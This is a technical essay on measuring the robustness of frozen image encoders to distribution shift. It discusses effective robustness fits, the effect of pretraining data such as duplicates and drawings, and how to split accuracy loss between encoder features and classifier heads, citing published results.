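This method fits a plane instead of a line. The YFCC images have captions but no class labels, so a test set was created by matching the captions to ImageNet class names. The same was done for LAION, the web collection. Each plane was fitted to over 100 models, some trained on mixtures of ImageNet and captioned images.

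| Average effective robustness over four shifted sets | ImageNet reference only | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP models trained on YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| CLIP models trained on LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The second reference also improved the fit much more where LAION was involved. R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 on ImageNet-Sketch. The average for larger LAION models not used in the fit fell from +22.6 points to +1.3, although they kept an advantage of 7.5 points on ImageNet-R.

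Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once one accounts for their accuracy on data like their training data. I think the evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Their method assumes that ImageNet and LAION images are closer to each other than to the shifted images. But a web collection like LAION may contain drawings. If it does, accuracy on LAION partly measures the ability to recognise drawings, and correcting for it would remove some of what the test was meant to measure. The correction does show that the advantage comes with the training data, but the models still recognise sketches just as well.

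The method isn't practical yet for most frozen encoders. It requires knowing the pretraining data, and DINOv3 learned from images without captions, so labels for a second reference set would have to come from elsewhere. It's also less clear that the method is needed, because all the probes in a comparison are trained on ImageNet photographs, which makes ImageNet a fairer reference for them than for zero-shot classifiers. Shi and colleagues tested zero-shot and fine-tuned models, not linear probes, so we don't know how much of the bias remains for probes. They also left out ImageNet-A because of its filtering.

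### Nine frozen encoders

The DINOv3 paper is the best available case for trying this, because Siméoni and colleagues tested nine frozen encoders with the same kind of linear probe and the same number of patch tokens. The April 2026 journal version has the same figures and adds no newer encoders. All columns are accuracies in per cent except the last, where lower is better.

| Encoder | Pretraining | Ordinary | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | C (mCE) |
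|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Captioned images | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captioned images | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| AM-RADIO | Imitates several encoders | 88.0 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | Captioned images | 87.9 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
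| EVA-CLIP | Captioned images | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| Franca | Images only | 84.8 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP have the same ordinary accuracy, so any common line predicts the same shifted accuracy for both, and we can compare them directly. EVA-CLIP leads by 7.1 points on ImageNet-A and by 2.9 on both ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. AIMv2 leads by 3.1 on ImageNet-Sketch and has the better corruption error, 29.5 against 33.0. The accuracy differences are all too large to be sampling error, except for a negligible gap on ImageNetV2. So even when two encoders have equal ordinary accuracy, which one is more robust can depend on the benchmark. EVA-CLIP also has 18 billion weights to AIMv2's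 3 billion, so it is hard to attribute its leads to the training method.

To compare encoders with different ordinary accuracies, we need a line that predicts accuracy under shift from ordinary accuracy. The next table compares each encoder with a line fitted to the other eight on logit axes, using the published figures. We leave out ImageNet-A because its trend bends, and ImageNet-C because mCE is not an accuracy. For ordinary accuracy we use all 1,000 classes, since the paper doesn't give it for the smaller class lists. Taori and colleagues found that this substitution didn't distort their results.

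| Encoder | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.0 | +1.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| DINOv3 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +2.6 | +4.9 |
| AM-RADIO | +0.2 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −5.1 |
| AIMv2 | −0.4 | −4.1 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| EVA-CLIP | −0.7 | −0.9 | −3.3 | −0.6 |
| DINOv2 | +0.5 | −1.9 | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| Web-DINO | +0.1 | +2.6 | +7.9 | +10.4 |
| Franca | −0.5 | +4.5 | −9.9 | −5.5 |

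DINOv3 is above the line on all four sets, which is consistent with it being robust for its ordinary accuracy. But eight encoders don't determine the line very precisely. If the scatter around it is roughly normal, the 95% range on ObjectNet for a new encoder with DINOv3's ordinary accuracy is 64% to 82%, which includes DINOv3's 79.0%. The result also depends on which encoders are in the baseline. Without the Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, DINOv3's ObjectNet advantage grows from 4.9 points to 7.2.

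Web-DINO exceeds the baseline line on ObjectNet by far the most, with 69.7% accuracy against a predicted 59.3%. It and Franca are the only two encoders below 87% ordinary accuracy, so the predicted score for each depends mainly on the other. They differ by 15 points on ObjectNet, and Web-DINO's +10.4 and Franca's −5.5 largely reflect that gap. Removing Franca from the baseline raises Web-DINO's figure to +14.8, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the line then has to extend below all its remaining points. For recognising household objects, the Perception Encoder is still the better choice, with 80.2% accuracy on ObjectNet.

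Label errors also matter at this level of accuracy. The nine encoders span 4.5 points on the original validation labels but only 1.9 on the corrected ImageNet-ReaL labels (88.6% to 90.5%). DINOv3's ObjectNet result is judged against a line fitted to the other eight encoders. Accuracy on the original labels explains 79% of the variation in those encoders' ObjectNet accuracy, while ReaL accuracy explains only 34%. DINOv3 is still about 4 points above the line fitted with ReaL accuracy, but the poor fit makes that line a weak standard for judging it.

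More baseline models would help most. Encoder families usually come in several sizes, and fitting the same probe on all of them would fill in the range below 87%. Fitting heads on only a half or a tenth of the ImageNet photographs might also work. Less training data moves complete classifiers along the line, but someone would first have to check that the same is true of frozen encoders. Taori and colleagues also refitted their line 1,000 times on random resamples of the models, which shows how much β depends on the particular models in the baseline. A paper that reports effective robustness should include the range of β across these resamples, the baseline models and their heads, the values of w and b, and both raw accuracies.

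## Checking what the encoder has already seen

Effective robustness can show that an encoder recognises more sketches than its ordinary accuracy predicts, but not why. One possible reason is that its pretraining images included those very sketches, or many others like them. This *pretraining exposure* takes three forms, and each changes the meaning of a high score:

- *Copies of test images.* The score partly reflects particular images that the encoder trained on, so it may overstate accuracy on new ones.
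- *Images of the same style.* The score still describes new sketches fairly well, but it's a poor guide to styles that were absent from pretraining.
- *Images selected for their resemblance to ImageNet.* The score may overstate how well the encoder does on objects unlike ImageNet's. Such images also raise ordinary accuracy, the baseline for judging everything else.

### Copies explain little

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for copies of test images in LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million images. They computed features for every image with a CLIP encoder and counted a test image as duplicated if any training image's features were within a distance of 0.05 of its own.

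| Test set | Test images with a near-copy in ImageNet's training set | Test images with a near-copy in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 1,336 (2.7%) | 70 (0.1%) |
| ImageNetV2 | 10 (0.1%) | 24 (0.2%) |
| ImageNet-R | 104 (0.3%) | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| ImageNet-A | 10 (0.1%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 0 |

A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M classified 49.4% of all the sketches correctly, and about 69% of those with a near-copy in its training data. Leaving those sketches out of the test would lower its score by only 0.6 points. Even if every correct answer on them depended on the copy, the copies would account for 2.1 points of the score.

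The validation photographs have more near-copies in ImageNet's training set than in LAION, and the head trains on that set with labels. If an encoder with 88% accuracy got all the duplicated photographs right, its ordinary accuracy would be about 0.3 points too high. Copies in a self-supervised encoder's pretraining data probably matter less, because they have no label or caption naming the object.

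### Tracing CLIP's robustness to its images

Researchers have studied exposure mostly in CLIP, because they can retrain it on public data. OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, half as many as most ImageNet classifiers. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for this smaller drop: the number of training images, the kind of images, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together in feature space and pushes other pairs apart.

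To isolate the effect of the captions, they needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced 463,622 ImageNet training photographs back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags, which name the class for 94% of the images. They then trained the same vision network on these photographs, either with captions or with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on the shifted sets, so the captions added no effective robustness. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

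These models were weak, though. The best one trained on the plain captions got 31.5% of ordinary photographs right but only 2.7% of sketches, so a difference on sketches would be hard to detect.

A second experiment avoids some of this problem by starting from the captioned YFCC images, on which CLIP does become more robust. Fang and colleagues took an encoder trained on these images with SimCLR, which uses no text, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description matched exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

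Prompts and the training loss didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Over a hundred prompt variations changed effective robustness only as mixing in random guesses would. Encoders pretrained on ImageNet alone with contrastive and related methods (SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV) had little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had ruled out the number of training images, which only moves a model along the trend line. That left the kind of images CLIP was trained on as the main cause. For frozen encoders, the ImageNet-only result is the most relevant because it suggests that self-supervised learning alone doesn't make features robust.

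### Removing the closest matches

Fang and colleagues didn't establish which property of the images matters. An obvious candidate is that LAION contains pictures much closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) measured closeness as the cosine similarity between CLIP features. CLIP got 35% of sketches right when the nearest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and 69% when LAION contained a near-copy.

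This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because a conventional drawing of a common object has more look-alikes on the web and is probably easier to recognise anyway. So they also removed the look-alikes and retrained the model:

1. For each test sketch, find the most similar ImageNet training image and note the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the sketch than that.
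3. Train CLIP from scratch on the remaining images.

Researchers started with 201 million images, a deduplicated LAION plus the ImageNet training set, and deleted 8.3 million so that LAION was no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

The 5.4-point loss on sketches is probably real. ObjectNet accuracy varied by more than a point between training sets that differed only slightly, which gives a rough idea of the noise, and the loss on sketches is well beyond that. But it is a small part of CLIP's advantage. According to the trend for ImageNet classifiers, a model with the same ordinary accuracy should get about 14% of the sketches right, so some 30 points remained unexplained.

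### Training without any drawings

The deletions had removed only the closest matches, so LAION still contained many other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to remove the whole style. One of them labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by whether the image kept its fine texture. The team then trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images the classifiers accepted in a validation sample were classified correctly.

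By this strict count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 training set from which the team had removed close matches to all six test sets.

The classifiers picked out 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The team trained CLIP from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy on five photographic test sets and seven rendition sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. For the last column, the team also cleaned the rendition sets, which contain some images that aren't clearly renditions. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images labelled by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

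| Training images | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |

Accuracy on the cleaned rendition sets dropped by more than half when the training data contained no renditions, and the relative drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Models trained only on renditions did well on renditions but much less well on photographs.

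The natural-only set also lacks ambiguous images, but adding back clear renditions alone restored accuracy. The sets may also differ in which objects they show, since the team didn't control for that.

On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, effective robustness was about the same whether or not the training data included renditions. Exposure to renditions therefore explains much of CLIP's success on art, but not its success on difficult photographs. LAION may also have more varied poses and backgrounds than ImageNet, but these experiments didn't test that.

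The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a challenge to the earlier one. Close matches to the test sketches accounted for about 5 points, and drawings in general for far more. Both studies tested zero-shot CLIP models, so they don't show how much drawings in pretraining help a linear probe on a self-supervised encoder.

### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 trained on

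All three forms of exposure need to be considered for Meta's encoders, although their developers took precautions against copies. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues removed web images too similar to the training or test images of their benchmarks, which cut the pool from 1.1 billion to 744 million. They describe this filter only for the web pool. The 14.2 million ImageNet-22k images went into the pretraining set as they were.

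Most of the remaining pretraining images were chosen because they resemble ImageNet. Oquab and colleagues used a self-supervised encoder to compute features for the web images, then retrieved those nearest to images from *seed datasets*, existing collections used as examples of what to look for. They took 4 web images for each ImageNet-22k image and 32 for each ImageNet-1k training image. Together with ImageNet-22k, these retrievals make up 112 million of the 142 million pretraining images, or 79%. The other seed datasets include images of pets, cars, flowers and museum artworks. They retrieved a million images using the artworks, so some of the encoder's exposure to art was deliberate.

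For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion public Instagram images and combined three sources:

- 1.69 billion images chosen by clustering the pool and sampling evenly across clusters, so that common subjects don't crowd out rare ones
- images retrieved for their similarity to seed datasets
- public datasets, including ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-22k

They also used only ImageNet-1k images in 10% of the training updates. The main phase had a million updates of 4,096 images each, so those 10% covered about 410 million images, or 320 passes through the ImageNet-1k training set. The other 90% would cover the clustered images only about twice, even if they used no other images.

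In a shorter experiment, Siméoni and colleagues compared the sources by training one model on each and fitting a head.

| Pretraining images | Ordinary validation | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Instagram pool | 84.8% | 70.3% |
| Clustering | 85.4% | 72.3% |
| Retrieval | 86.7% | 70.7% |
| Full mixture | 87.2% | 72.8% |

Retrieval raised ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points but ObjectNet accuracy by only 0.4, while clustering raised them by 0.6 and 2.0 points. These are single runs, but they suggest that choosing images for their resemblance to seed datasets such as ImageNet can make an encoder look less robust. The retrieval model looks less robust because its ObjectNet accuracy exceeds the raw model's by less than the trend line predicts.

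### What remains of "learning without labels"

A control experiment with DINOv2 supports the claim that good features can be learned without labels. Oquab and colleagues removed all the ImageNet-1k classes from ImageNet-22k before pretraining, and the resulting features still separated those 1,000 classes almost as well. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.6 points, to 85.3%, and ImageNet-A accuracy by 3.2 points, to 70.3%.

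The published encoders learned from images that people had selected, either directly or through retrieval. People collected ImageNet class by class and checked the images, and retrieval extends their choices to images from the web. An encoder trained on the raw Instagram pool still scored 84.8% on ordinary photographs, so label-free learning works without this selection, but less well.

The DINOv3 results also show that an encoder trained without captions can match caption-trained ones on most shifted test sets. They don't show that training without captions makes features more robust, because the other encoders were trained on different images. Fang and colleagues found that the images mattered far more than the captions, so any comparison of training methods should use the same training images.

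### Coverage or extrapolation?

Training on drawings is a legitimate and sensible way to build an encoder for drawings, and Fang and colleagues regard better dataset design as a promising route to robustness.

The later CLIP experiments also support this. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions nearly doubled accuracy on renditions without reducing accuracy on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. They also found that a mixture does best overall, though their text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether it should contain more photographs or more renditions.

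Broad pretraining data can also help with images that the seed datasets were not chosen to cover. Oquab and colleagues left iNaturalist out of their seed datasets, but accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 was 82.3% with the curated pretraining set, compared with 68.0% with a random web sample of the same size.

The objection is that no collection covers every kind of image. A developer can't gather images from a camera that doesn't exist yet, and medical scans or photographs from some regions may be scarce in web data. For such images, we need to know how well an encoder *extrapolates*, meaning how well it handles kinds of images missing from its training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that web-scale training only makes encoders appear to have this ability.

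Both sides can accept all the numbers in the CLIP table, but they disagree about what a robustness score should measure. If it should measure coverage, CLIP's score on cleaned renditions is about 40%, because that is how well a model trained on ordinary web data recognises drawings. If it should measure extrapolation, the score is 18%. The 40% figure is the better guide to performance on future drawings of the usual kinds, and the 18% figure is better for a style as foreign to the training data as drawings are to photographs.

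In an intermediate case, a model has trained on drawings of cats and photographs of dogs, but not on drawings of dogs. To recognise a drawn dog, it must combine a familiar object with a familiar style. The 2023 team left open whether CLIP can do this, and their deletions don't settle it because many drawings of the same classes probably remained.

### How to check an encoder

When the pretraining images are available, four checks show how much exposure matters.

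**The search for copies should use a different network from the encoder under test.** The encoder may give nearly identical features to any two toucan drawings, or different features to an image and its cropped copy. A network built for copy detection, such as the one Oquab and colleagues used, is a better choice. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked their CLIP-based similarity measure against a larger CLIP model and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93, but two CLIP models may make the same mistakes. The researcher should look at some pairs above and below the similarity threshold, then report the number of copies in each test set and the accuracy with and without them. The search is feasible at scale, since Meta's deduplication and retrieval for DINOv2 took less than two days on 160 GPUs.

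Labelling a random sample of 2,000 pretraining images gives an estimate of how common each style is. This takes two or three hours at the pace of the annotator who labelled the LAION images, 750 to 1,000 per hour. If 10% of the sample are renditions, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.3 percentage points.

To check whether exposure to similar images helps, the researcher finds the most similar pretraining image for each test image, groups the test images into similarity bins 0.05 wide, and computes the accuracy in each bin. A steep rise in accuracy with similarity suggests that exposure helps, but the images in the higher bins may also be easier. A control encoder that has not seen the similar images helps to separate the two explanations. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% in the lowest bin to 80% in the highest for the tested encoder, and from 30% to 45% for the control on the same images.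 Easier images could then explain about 15 points of the 30-point rise, and exposure might explain the other 15.

One check is to train a control encoder on ImageNet only, ideally with the same architecture, loss and number of updates as the tested encoder. Published encoders need no extra training but are a much rougher substitute, as these results from the DINOv2 paper show.

| Frozen encoder | Pretraining images | Ordinary | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
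|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, huge | ImageNet-1k | 76.6% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 10.2% |
| iBOT, large | ImageNet-22k | 82.3% | 51.0% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million, mostly from the web | 81.1% | 53.7% | 41.2% | 33.5% |
| DINOv2, large | 142 million, mostly from the web | 86.3% | 74.4% | 59.3% | 71.3% |

The large DINOv2 model beats iBOT by more than 20 points on both rendition sets. The small DINOv2 model, which has about the same ordinary accuracy as iBOT, leads by less than 3 points. It isn't clear which comparison is fairer, because the encoders also differ in training recipe, and Meta trained both of these DINOv2 models to imitate its largest one.

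Training an encoder to imitate another can also make it a poor control. The Proteus encoders, for instance, imitate DINOv2 and may have inherited the effects of its web data along with its features. ImageNet itself contains some drawings, perhaps 5,000 to 15,000 based on the 2024 classifiers. These drawings seem harmless, since ResNets trained only on ImageNet's natural images performed about the same as those trained on random ImageNet samples.

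### When the pretraining data is closed

For many encoders, outsiders can't run the first three checks because the developer hasn't released the images. An ImageNet-only control is still possible if the training code is public. Beyond that, a paper should report:

- what the developer has disclosed about the sources, the collection date and the seed datasets, including whether ImageNet is among them and how much of the training it takes up
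- which test sets the developer checked for copies, and how
- scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as accuracy on renditions, without calling those images unseen
- accuracy on a few hundred images made after the collection date, which rules out copies but not familiar styles
- accuracy on deliberately unusual images, such as LAION-C

LAION can also stand in for the unavailable pretraining data. The researcher bins the test images by their similarity to LAION images and reports accuracy separately for the least similar bins. Test images without a close match in such a large web collection are less likely to have had one in the encoder's pretraining set, though a private collection may well contain kinds of images that LAION lacks.

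## Telling a failure of the encoder from a failure of the classifier

An encoder's score on drawings also depends on the head, so a low score doesn't prove that the encoder's features are bad. The encoder may give drawn toucans and drawn hornbills such similar features that no head could tell them apart. Or the features may still separate the two birds, but the head learned its boundary from photographs and puts it in the wrong place for drawings. In the first case, the user probably needs a different encoder. In the second, training a new head on a few thousand labelled drawings may solve the problem.

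### One score, two causes

Suppose an encoder computes only two features, z₁ and z₂, and the test set has equal numbers of toucans and flamingos. On sharp photographs, z₁ separates the two species, so the head predicts "toucan" whenever z₁ is above 0. The table compares two hypothetical kinds of blur.

| Images | z₁ for toucans | z₁ for flamingos | Old boundary, z₁ = 0 | Best new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
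| Sharp | 1 to 3 | −3 to −1 | 100% | 100% |
| Blur that moves every image by (−3.5, 1) | −2.5 to −0.5 | −6.5 to −4.5 | 50% | 100%, at z₁ = −3.5 |
| Blur that mixes the classes | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |

With the old head, both kinds of blur give 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. But the first leaves the toucans and flamingos as far apart as before, while the second removes the difference between them (assuming z₂ doesn't separate them either).

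If a shift adds the same vector t to every feature vector z, the classifier head is easy to repair in any number of dimensions. Its scores change from Wz + b to Wz + b + Wt, and replacing the offsets b with b − Wt restores the original scores without changing W. Real corruptions move the features of different images by different amounts, so the usual test refits W as well.

### Fitting a second head

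The test works like this:

1. Freeze the encoder and fit the usual head on ordinary ImageNet photographs.
2. Split the shifted set in two, keeping all copies of one picture on the same side.
3. Fit a second head on the first part, using the same features and the same kind of head.
4. Test both heads on the second part.

Let A_ref be the original head's accuracy on reference images, A_old its accuracy on shifted images, and A_new the refitted head's accuracy on shifted images. Then

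A_ref − A_old = (A_new − A_old) + (A_ref − A_new)

In an invented example, a model scores 85% on reference images and 50% on shifted images with its original head. Refitting the head for the shift raises the second score to 75%. The new head recovers 25 of the 35 points lost, and the other 10 remain.

Calling those 10 points the encoder's fault requires three assumptions.

**The test needs enough labels.** Half of ImageNet-R provides about 75 images per class, but half of ImageNetV2 provides only 5, far too few to fit thousands of weights per class. Fitting a third head on equally few ordinary photographs measures the effect of having so few labels. If that head reached only 79% on reference images instead of 85%, the shortage of labels could explain 6 of the 10 points.

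The shifted images must also be as easy to classify as the reference images, because wrong labels and cluttered scenes lower A_new with any encoder. All three accuracies should cover the same classes.

Finally, both heads must belong to the same family. If the first is linear and the second attentive, the improvement reflects both the new data and the more flexible head. Even with two linear heads, failure shows only that a weighted sum of these features can't separate the classes. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard useful information toward the last layer. They refitted the classifier on selected features from all layers and got significantly better results on several benchmarks.

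ImageNet-C suits this test best. A researcher can use the released software to corrupt ImageNet training photographs, which gives plenty of labelled examples, and every corrupted test image has a clean version. ObjectNet can't be used because of its licence, and ImageNet-Sketch needs care because it contains flipped copies of images.

### Three encoders with the same score

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, used this decomposition to compare ways of training an encoder. (This isn't the team that proposed two reference sets for effective robustness. Confusingly, the 2022 paper uses "effective robustness" for the plain drop in accuracy.)

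Their most extreme test joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle, and the task is to recognise the vehicle. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane, so the digit alone is enough to get the right answer. In the shifted images, the pairing is random. The team trained encoders on the original pairs, froze them, and fitted one head on the original pairs and another on the random ones. The table gives averages for each type of training. Its first two columns were calculated from the published figures.

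| Training | Reference | Shifted, original head | Shifted, refitted head | Recovered by the head | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoders | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% | 29.3 | 20.0 |
| With labels | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% | 0.8 | 47.6 |

With the original head, all three kinds of encoder score close to chance. Refitting the head shows that the self-supervised encoders and the autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, kept most of the information about the vehicle. The encoder trained with labels did not, at least in a form that a linear head could use. Its training did not require this information, since the digit was enough to predict the label.

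Real images gave less dramatic results. Shi and colleagues tested tissue scans from new hospitals and refitted the head on 10% of the shifted test images. This raised accuracy from about 81% to 89.8% for self-supervised encoders and from 79% to 86.8% for the one trained with labels. The remaining gaps were 1.6 and 3.5 points, so most of the loss came from the head.

The team also tested satellite images, scoring each encoder on the group where it did worst. They emphasise that the remaining gap was much smaller for self-supervised encoders (9.1 points) than for the encoder trained with labels (37.7 points). But the encoder trained with labels was more accurate on the shifted images (35.6%, compared with 29.6%). Its gap was larger mainly because its accuracy on reference images was about 73%, compared with 39% for the self-supervised encoders. A small remaining gap can therefore mean that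 an encoder had low accuracy even on the reference images.

These encoders were small and learned from each task's own training images. The results show that the decomposition can reveal something the ordinary score doesn't, but we can't infer from them how much of DINOv3's gap on sketches would come from the encoder and how much from the classifier.

### When the features already suffice

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether a single head could work for both old and new kinds of image. They used datasets that show the same classes in several *domains*, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all domains but one, froze it, and fitted a linear head on images from every domain, including the one left out. They call this "cheating", although they did not train on the test images.

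The cheating head was roughly 10–15 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods. It usually came close to a network trained end to end with access to the missing domain, but was about 5 points behind on a few domains. So the fine-tuned features were mostly good enough, and the main difficulty was finding the right boundary without examples from the missing domain.

When Rosenfeld and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and used test-domain labels to fit a linear head on the pretrained features, accuracy was not reliably good. A linear head therefore can't reach good accuracy on just any large set of features, and their main result may not hold for a frozen encoder that was never fine-tuned for the task. Current encoders have much better features than a ResNet-50, so they may do better, but this has to be tested.

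They also tried to improve the head without images from the missing domain, by rescaling each training domain's features to a common spread. This gained about 3 points over an ordinary linear head on each domain of one collection, but lost almost 4 on one domain of another. The method needs several labelled training domains, and a standard ImageNet probe has only one.

### Retraining the last layer against shortcuts

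In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that rely on a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the correct label in training but doesn't cause it. One dataset, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto backgrounds, with 95% of the training birds on the background that matches their type. Another, CelebA, is used to test hair colour classification in portraits, and only 1% of its images show blond men.

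Fitting a new last layer to a normally trained network, using a small set with equal numbers from each group, raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both, because the spurious cue helps on typical images.

A separate experiment supports the view that the features were fine. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which every bird had the matching background. It got 38.4% right in the worst group, but 94% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

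The paper's title slightly overstates the result, though. When the team joined digits to photographs of cars and trucks so that digit and vehicle were perfectly correlated, they couldn't recover the vehicle accurately from the features, much as in the experiment with cars and planes. Retraining also requires images in which the shortcut fails, and *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this need for a group-balanced set. If every shifted image contained the same shortcut, the refitted head would learn it again and the encoder would look better than it is.

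Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted new heads to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using Stylized ImageNet either alone or with the ordinary photographs. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures.

| What was trained, and on which images | Ordinary | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, ordinary | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
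| New head only, stylised | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| New head only, both | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network, both | 74.6% | 27.6% | 45.7% |

On ImageNet-R, the new head fitted on both kinds of image gained 3.4 points, nearly as much as retraining the whole network. On ImageNet-C, it gained 0.9 of a possible 5.9 points. This hints that the ResNet-50's trouble with corrupted images lies more in its features than in its head. But no head was fitted on corrupted images or on ImageNet-R, so these results don't show how much of either gap comes from the features and how much from the head.

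The head fitted only on stylised images lost 11 points on ordinary photographs. Points lost on stylised images can therefore be "recoverable by the head" even if no single head can recover them and keep its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Fitting another head on a mixture of both kinds of image, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, tests directly whether one head can do both.

### How far the features move

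A more direct approach is to measure how much a corruption changes the features. *Towards Better Understanding of Domain Shift on Linear-Probed Visual Foundation Models* argues that linear-probe studies mostly report accuracy and give little insight into how encoders represent shifts.

For an image whose features move from z to z + d, the obvious measure is the length of d. But the head keeps preferring class k to class j as long as

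(w_k − w_j) · (z + d) + b_k − b_j > 0

so only the part of d along w_k − w_j affects that choice. In the two-feature example, a toucan at (2, 0) can move 10 units to (2, 10) and remain a toucan, while a move of 2.5 units to (−0.5, 0) makes it a flamingo. With 1,000 classes, the differences between rows of W span at most 999 dimensions. An encoder with 4,096 features therefore has at least 3,097 dimensions in which movement can't change any prediction.

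Distances measured on a real encoder are also only weakly related to accuracy. Fröhling (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Embedding Space of the DINOv2 Vision Transformer*, averaged the class tokens of DINOv2 ViT-S/14 over each of 200 classes. The movement in the table is the distance between a class's average on ordinary images and its average on shifted ones, summed over the 384 features. The accuracies are for each whole image set and come from Meta's released head with its patch-token weights deleted, so they are lower than a properly fitted class-token head would give.

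| Test images | Average movement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 194 | 67.7% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 318 | 54.9% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 4 | 391 | 45.6% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 478 | 33.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 419 | 42.4% |
| ImageNetV2, MatchedFrequency | 244 | 66.9% |
| ImageNetV2, TopImages | 235 | 76.4% |

Within ImageNet-C, accuracy tends to be lower when movement is larger. The relation is weaker across other sets. The two ImageNetV2 versions move by almost the same amount, yet their accuracies differ by more than 9 points. ImageNetV2 distances are somewhat inflated because each average comes from only ten new photographs.

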